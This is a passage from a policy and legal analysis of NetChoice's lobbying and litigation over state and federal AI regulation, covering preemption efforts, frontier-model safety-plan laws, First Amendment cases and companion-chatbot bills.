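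The Senate could pass the bill by a simple majority only if its provisions concerned the budget. Senator Ted Cruz therefore linked the moratorium to federal broadband money, and the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that this met the requirement. NetChoice responded with a statement urging senators to "Stop the Red Tape Patchwork". On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank that opposed the moratorium, blames its defeat on procedural problems and vague wording that covered more than Cruz's team had publicly claimed. The margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz voted for removal once the moratorium was sure to fail.

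State officials of both parties had objected. Forty attorneys general wrote to Congress in May 2025 that the House bill would stop states from protecting their residents without creating any federal protection. In June, 260 state legislators from all 50 states asked Congress to reject it. They wanted to be able to respond as the technology changed, which the bill would have prevented for ten years.

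In response to the complaint about a gap, NetChoice argues that existing law already covers many harms. States could still have enforced general laws against fraud and discrimination, and Hedger later described the FTC as a "cop on the beat" for deceptive uses of AI. NetChoice also argues that the pause would be temporary and would give Congress time to write a national standard.

Existing laws against fraud and discrimination work fairly well for a biased hiring tool or a scam, but badly for frontier models, because they do not require a developer to publish a safety plan or report that a model has escaped its control. A federal standard would depend on Congress, which had not managed to pass a comprehensive AI law while the states were free to regulate. A ten-year pause on state regulation would have given the industry most of what it wanted at the start, leaving it with less reason to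 support a federal law later.

NetChoice might have eased this worry by proposing a federal standard of its own. It did so for privacy, with a model bill that would let people see and delete their personal information, have the FTC and state attorneys general enforce the law, and preempt state privacy laws. In its federal AI filings, NetChoice asks for a "light-touch" or "uniform" standard but does not specify what developers should have to do about catastrophic risk.

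### Executive Order 14365 and the FTC

Republicans tried again that November to preempt state enforcement of AI laws, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise wanted to put preemption in the annual defense bill but conceded in December that the bill was not the "best place" for it, according to Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*.

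President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365. It aimed for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to WLF (2026), a free-market legal foundation. The order provided for a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened the broadband funding of states with laws the administration considered onerous. NetChoice applauded the order on December 11, calling the federal government "the appropriate regulator to govern interstate commerce like AI tools".

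An executive order cannot cancel state laws by itself. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, threatened to sue over this one. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, including two Republicans, opposed a separate effort at the Federal Communications Commission to preempt state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* describes both disputes. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported six months after the order that states had kept legislating.

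The order also directed the FTC to explain when its power over deceptive business practices overrides state AI laws. The theory is that a state law requiring a company to alter a model's truthful answers forces the company to deceive its customers, which federal law forbids. The FTC proposed a policy statement on this in July 2026.

Hedger supported the aim but doubted that the statement could achieve it. He wrote in NetChoice's comments that the statement would not have the force of law and that the relevant section of the FTC Act contains no preemption clause. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, courts also no longer defer to an agency's reading of its own powers. A company that relied on the statement would have no real defense against a state attorney general. Even the Justice Department made constitutional claims instead of arguing preemption when it joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's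 act. Hedger asked for a statute with an express preemption clause and, until Congress passed one, protection from FTC penalties for companies that followed state law in good faith. He also called the Colorado act the state's "previous AI law", which suggests that the leading example in NetChoice's 2025 filing was already out of date.

This is the most careful of NetChoice's federal filings, partly because NetChoice tells a friendly administration that the administration's plan will not work. NetChoice also asks the FTC to distinguish developers from deployers. Hedger used the example of a startup that builds a customer service assistant on another company's model. The startup writes the instructions, designs the interface and communicates with customers, while the developer may not know the product exists. He concluded that the startup, not the developer, owes customers any disclosure.

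The principle that duties should go to whoever can carry them out is sensible, but it does not help NetChoice much on frontier models. The developer is the obvious choice for testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, because a startup that rents the model lacks the means to run such tests and has no control over how the developer trains the next version.

### The Obernolte-Trahan bill

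Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a more complete proposal, the draft Great American AI Act, on June 4, 2026. It pairs federal duties on catastrophic risk with the three-year bar on state laws reported in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could not require tests before a model's release but could still regulate how people and businesses use AI, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

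This distinction between development and use fits poorly with NetChoice's account of the patchwork. The draft would displace the frontier-model laws, which are now much alike, but would probably spare most of the laws on automated decisions, which differ more. An employer might still have to comply with Colorado's law, for example.

NetChoice nevertheless welcomed the draft as a "great start". Hedger praised the draft's federal standard and its focus on punishing people who misuse AI instead of imposing what he called unfair liability on developers. He objected to its "aggressive auditing regime" and to data-sharing duties that he thought could expose trade secrets. NetChoice had also objected to audits in Illinois, partly because Illinois relied on auditing standards that did not exist. A federal law could resolve that objection by creating the standards first. Hedger's complaint about the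 federal draft suggests that NetChoice also dislikes audits for other reasons, and that it would accept a national rule more readily if the rule required less.

Critics of the draft accepted that it would set federal duties but didn't think these were worth giving up state laws for. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, said the draft could block privacy, antidiscrimination and AI safety protections. That claim may be too broad, because the draft leaves room for rules on how AI is used, but the two sides could litigate for years over which laws "target" development. MacKenzie made a similar objection for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation in *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws*. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the bill "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the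 bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

Haworth's objection is the harder one for NetChoice to answer. Federal law often sets a minimum that states may exceed, and Congress could have done the same here. NetChoice would correctly reply that a minimum leaves the patchwork of state laws in place. But if the federal duties proved too weak during the three-year ban, only Congress could strengthen them.

### The White House offer and the new Congress

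Within a week of the draft's release, the White House was discussing another bargain. Stan (2026) reported in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* that the deal would combine three years of preemption with the Kids Online Safety Act, federal age verification, and the NO FAKES Act, which concerns unauthorized digital copies of people. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had sponsored the amendment removing the 2025 moratorium, was leading the work on the text.

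The offer would have required NetChoice to accept national rules it considers unconstitutional in exchange for a national rule on AI. NetChoice has long fought the Kids Online Safety Act, and Bos wrote in 2025 that age checks for lawful content were inappropriate "at any level of government".

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. In September, Roll Call found that no AI safety bill had a critical mass of support, including the Obernolte-Trahan bill, which its sponsors had introduced by then. Trump had called the danger from AI a "hoax" and written that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, so it is hard to tell what he wants from the "one Federal Standard" he demanded in 2025. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak.

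Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reports that the party plans bills on independent testing of advanced models and on when AI companies are liable for harm. Trahan intends to pursue both. NetChoice could therefore get serious negotiations over a national rule, but one stricter than SB 53.

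Trump could veto such a bill, and Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. Londono argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) that the possible veto gives Congress a reason to choose light regulation. But Democrats could also attach AI rules to bills that Congress must pass each year, as Republicans tried to do with preemption and the defense bill. Until one side succeeds, companies have to keep following the state laws, and Morgan Lewis warned in *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) that even a federal law might leave some of those in force.

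## Court cases on free speech and what they mean for AI laws

NetChoice does not appear to have sued over an AI law. A search found no such suit, and none of the 27 cases on its litigation page has an AI law in its name. Most are about social media and children, and a few are about taxes or online marketplaces. But NetChoice has backed other companies in AI cases. It filed a brief supporting X's challenge to a California law on deceptive election content, and another supporting Anthropic in a copyright dispute with music publishers. It also praised xAI's suit against Colorado's law on automated decisions. NetChoice's staff cite its social media rulings when they oppose AI bills, and a court hearing a challenge to a frontier-model law would probably start from some of the same rulings.

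### How NetChoice sues

NetChoice usually sues after a governor has signed a bill but before the law takes effect. It claims that the law violates the First Amendment and asks for a preliminary injunction, which blocks enforcement while the case continues. The judge mainly considers whether NetChoice is likely to win the case. In a typical example, NetChoice filed its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) against Nebraska's law on minors and social media on May 14, before the law was to take effect on July 1. But South Carolina's law on online services for minors took effect as soon as the governor signed it on February 5, 2026, and NetChoice sued four days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Youth Panic Playbook* (2026).

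Many of these lawsuits are facial challenges, which attack a law as a whole. They work well for a trade association because one victory protects all its members, and no member has to have its products examined in court. But a judge who rules before a law takes effect has no evidence of how it works in practice, and the Supreme Court has made facial challenges harder to win.

### Moody v. NetChoice and AI output

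In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws limiting how large social media companies could remove or demote users' posts, and NetChoice and another trade association sued both states. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority of the Supreme Court justices agreed that a company expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts under its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does. A state can't override those choices merely to get what it considers a better balance of views.

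However, the Court sent both cases back rather than strike down either law, because the lower courts had looked mainly at feeds such as Facebook's and had not considered what else the laws covered, such as direct messages. To win a facial challenge under the First Amendment, NetChoice had to show that a law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweighed its constitutional ones.

NetChoice treats *Moody* as covering AI, and said in its statement on xAI's suit, "Every stage of AI development involves subjective, protected editorial judgments." A developer does make something like an editorial judgment when it decides how a model should discuss abortion or which requests it should refuse, but it is hard to see one in protecting a model from theft or testing whether it can break into a power grid.

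*Moody* also concerned companies choosing among posts that people had written, and the majority expressly declined to address feeds that respond only to users' behavior. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, wrote separately about a hypothetical platform that tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and lets the tool decide what is hateful. She asked, without answering, whether a human being with First Amendment rights has then made an expressive choice. A chatbot's reply raises the same doubt more strongly, since perhaps no person chose or even foresaw the words. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a suit over a teenager's death, was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output of Character.AI's chatbots was speech.

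### The ruling on required reports

NetChoice's best precedent against AI disclosure laws comes from its challenge to California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, a 2022 law on children's privacy and safety online. The law required businesses to write a report before launching a service that children were likely to use. They had to assess, among other things, whether the service's design could expose children to harmful content, and plan how to reduce that risk.

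In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that the reporting requirement probably violated the First Amendment. California argued that the reports were confidential and only incidental to a law about data. The court replied that the law still made companies give opinions they might prefer to keep to themselves. The court also said the law made companies act as censors for the state, because they had to decide which material was harmful in order to reduce children's exposure to it. The ACLU had pointed out in a brief that such material might include news about school shootings or online support for a grieving teenager.

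The court applied strict scrutiny, which requires a state to show that its law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. California probably could not meet this test, because it had less restrictive options, such as encouraging voluntary content filters or enforcing existing criminal laws.

### Applying the ruling to a safety plan

In the RAISE Act letter, Hedger argued that requiring developers to describe how they "reduce the risk of critical harm" created the same First Amendment problem. For example, a state might require a developer to publish a plan explaining how it tests whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, protects the model from theft, and decides that the remaining risk is low enough for release.

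A court that followed *Bonta* would probably agree with Hedger that this is compelled speech. The developer must write and publish something it might have kept private, and the Ninth Circuit said that even purely commercial disclosures receive some First Amendment review. But the government may compel some speech if its reason is good enough, so the result depends mostly on how strict the review is.

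The Ninth Circuit chose strict scrutiny because California required companies to write reports that gave opinions on a controversial subject and made the companies act as censors. Much of the safety plan does neither, since which tests a developer ran is a matter of fact, and protecting a model from theft restricts nobody's speech. Hedger's comparison is stronger for the decision to release a model, because that depends on predicting how likely an AI catastrophe is, and people disagree sharply about that. A developer could also argue that it reduces the risk largely by training its model to refuse certain questions, so the law pushes it to limit what the model tells people. But laws such as SB 53 let developers write their own plans, and instructions for a biological weapon are a far narrower category than anything that might distress a child.

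The Ninth Circuit did not rule out laws of this kind. It wrote that making businesses report "certain types of risks potentially created by their services might not create a problem", and that the California law before it was flawed because it focused on disfavored speech. Hedger did not mention this passage in his letter. The passage does not settle whether the California and New York AI laws are constitutional, because the court was discussing reports to the government and those laws make developers publish their plans. Under strict scrutiny, a developer could argue that a confidential report to a regulator would prevent disasters just as well while burdening speech less.

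NetChoice could probably bring this claim as a facial challenge, because the requirement to publish a plan would raise the same objection for every large developer. It would have a better chance of using the precedent in a suit against California than in one against New York, where Ninth Circuit rulings do not bind federal courts.

### The case for required disclosure

Courts usually uphold laws that require businesses to disclose information about what they sell. The main precedent is *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements. It lets the government require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services, as long as the requirement is reasonable and not unduly burdensome. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court pointed the lower courts to the same precedent for the parts of the Florida and Texas laws that required platforms to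 explain why they had removed a post.

The closest test for AI so far is xAI's challenge to California's AB 2013. The law requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data, including its sources and whether it contains copyrighted or personal information. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of the decision. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers choose between models, and he found nothing in the law's text suggesting that California was trying to influence the models' output.

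He was less sure which test to apply. He leaned toward the commercial-speech test from *Central Hudson*, which is stricter than *Zauderer* but easier for a state to satisfy than strict scrutiny. Even under that test, he found that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning but not a likelihood. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* describes the institute's July 2026 brief, in which it asks the court to apply a relaxed standard to laws that promote accurate information about commercial products. A coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups joined another brief for California, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026).

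A victory for California would help SB 53 but would not guarantee that it survives a legal challenge. A list of datasets describes what a developer has already done, while a safety plan also contains judgments about danger. A safety plan is also harder to classify as commercial speech because, although customers may read it before choosing a model, its main purpose is to protect people who may never use the product. No court appears to have ruled on whether a state may require such a plan.

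### Mixed results in 2025 and 2026

NetChoice still wins often. It sued over two Arkansas social media laws in June 2025, and a federal judge blocked one in December and the other in April 2026, according to NetChoice. Another judge blocked Colorado's requirement that social media companies show warnings to minors. The state's appeal reached the Tenth Circuit in December 2025, and NetChoice (2026) cited the Colorado ruling when it asked a court to block warning labels in Minnesota.

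The California case has gone less well for NetChoice since 2024. A district judge had blocked the entire Design Code a second time, agreeing with NetChoice that the law's definition of covered services was unconstitutional. In *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), decided on March 12, the Ninth Circuit lifted most of that injunction because NetChoice had not shown the full range of businesses and activities the law covered. The court noted that after so many such cases NetChoice "is presumably aware of the expectations for a facial challenge". It also let California enforce a rule requiring companies to estimate children's ages or give all users a child's privacy protections.

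The 2024 ruling on reports still stands, and NetChoice won part of the 2026 appeal. The court kept the restrictions on manipulative design and the use of children's data blocked because terms such as "materially detrimental" and "best interests of children" were too vague. Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* explains that the court would not use the family-law meaning of "best interests" because family judges decide about one child at a time, while companies must predict effects on millions. That reasoning gives some support to Hedger's complaint about "unreasonable risk" in the original RAISE Act. It is weaker against SB 53, which sets numerical thresholds for a catastrophe.

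On June 18, 2026, the Sixth Circuit ruled for Ohio, whose law requires parental consent before children use social media. Masnick and Gellis, in *netchoice*, a collection of posts on the technology blog Techdirt, accuse the judges of falling for a "moral panic" and ignoring evidence that social media's effects on children are more complicated. The court later put its decision on hold pending Supreme Court review, NetChoice's *Litigation Center* reports. The Supreme Court had already sided with two states in 2025. It upheld Texas's age checks for pornography sites and let Mississippi enforce age checks on social media while NetChoice's suit continued, according to Bloomberg Government's *NetChoice Sues Virginia Over Social-Media Age-Verification Law* (2025).

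NetChoice has kept suing despite these losses. It challenged California's warning labels in the fall of 2026 and New York's on November 13. In the New York suit, it argued that the law compels companies "to speak the state's preferred message", according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*. That month it also sued over New York's SAFE for Kids Act and a Vermont law (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids' online laws*). A victory over warning labels would help anyone challenging a law that made chatbots display warnings, but it would help less against a law requiring a safety plan, because the developer writes the plan in its own words.

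### Bills on AI companions

The AI bills closest to NetChoice's social media cases concern companion chatbots, which act as a friend or confidant. States took up these bills after families sued over teenagers who had died by suicide or suffered severe distress following long conversations with chatbots, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* (2026).

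Connecticut's SB 5 would have barred companies from offering minors an AI companion if it was "reasonably foreseeable" that the companion was "capable of" certain behavior, including putting validation of the user's beliefs ahead of factual accuracy or the user's safety. In testimony signed by Hedger in March 2026, NetChoice objected that the state would have to decide what is true in conversations about religion, politics and personal values. It also argued that almost any good chatbot is capable of the forbidden behavior. Lilly had made the first objection in September 2025 to California's AB 1064, which also referred to factual accuracy. Lilly had also warned that companies would withdraw useful products for children.

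The objection about truth is strong when a child asks a chatbot about God but weak when a chatbot encourages a child to stop eating. A legislature could answer much of this objection by dropping "factual accuracy" and naming the dangerous conduct. The phrase "capable of" is a drafting problem because a company can reduce the chance of a bad answer but can rarely rule one out. Hedger made a similar complaint about the bill's definition of catastrophic risk, which he said did not depend on any demonstrated probability of harm.

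DelBianco's testimony on age checks was soon out of date. He cited a permanent injunction against Ohio's law, but three months later the Sixth Circuit ruled for the state. He also quoted a California judge's 2023 finding that age checks would lead companies to collect more data about children. Nine days after he testified, the Ninth Circuit faulted the same judge for assuming, in a later injunction, that companies would need more sensitive data to comply.

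Newsom vetoed AB 1064 in October 2025. He worried, as Lilly had, that the bill might end up keeping minors off chatbots altogether. He signed a milder law on companion chatbots at the same time. He also vetoed SB 7, the workplace AI bill that Lilly had opposed, but signed the warning-label bill that NetChoice is now challenging in court. A search did not find the outcome of Connecticut's SB 5.

### Section 230 and text that a model writes

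Section 230, a federal law from 1996, protects online services from most liability for information that someone else provides. If a user posts a defamatory review, the injured person can generally sue the user but not the website. The law does not protect a company that is even partly responsible for creating or developing the information.

That exception is a problem for AI developers because when a chatbot invents a crime and attributes it to a real person, the developer's model wrote the accusation and the user only asked a question. A developer could argue that the model only recombines other people's writing as the user instructs. This argument is more persuasive when a chatbot quotes a web page than when it writes something new, and the courts have not settled the matter.

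California's AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content, including AI-generated fakes. NetChoice (2025) argued in its brief that Section 230 overrides those duties, and the judge agreed that August. Applying Section 230 was easier there than it would be for a model's own words, because the platforms were hosting what users had posted, regardless of the software used to make it. A search found no position from NetChoice or DelBianco on whether Section 230 covers a model's own words.

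NetChoice's First Amendment argument would make it harder to claim Section 230 protection for chatbots, because answers that express the developer's editorial judgment are harder to describe as information from someone else. In August 2024, the Third Circuit relied on *Moody* to hold that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech and that Section 230 therefore did not protect them.

### Criticism of the lawsuits

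Child-safety advocates complain that NetChoice's suits leave children unprotected for years while the companies carry on. *NetChoice keeps fighting Arkansas efforts to regulate youth access to social media*, an article in the trade publication Biometric Update, charges more bluntly that "Silicon Valley is suing to keep damaging kids" and that NetChoice will consider any limit on social media unconstitutional.

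Lilly replied, as NetChoice usually does, that "an unconstitutional law protects no one". He argued that legislators get publicity for passing a law and face few consequences when a court strikes it down. NetChoice also says that parents should decide how their children use technology. The ACLU's brief in the California case shows that the free-speech concern is not just a pretext for protecting the companies' interests.

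But the reply holds only if the laws are unconstitutional, and a preliminary injunction does not establish that. In 2026 the Ninth Circuit found that NetChoice had not shown parts of California's 2022 Design Code to be invalid, yet injunctions had blocked even those parts for most of the time since September 2023. A similar delay to a frontier-AI law would let developers release several generations of models before they had to publish a safety plan. NetChoice could fairly answer that people silenced by a bad law cannot get the lost years back either.
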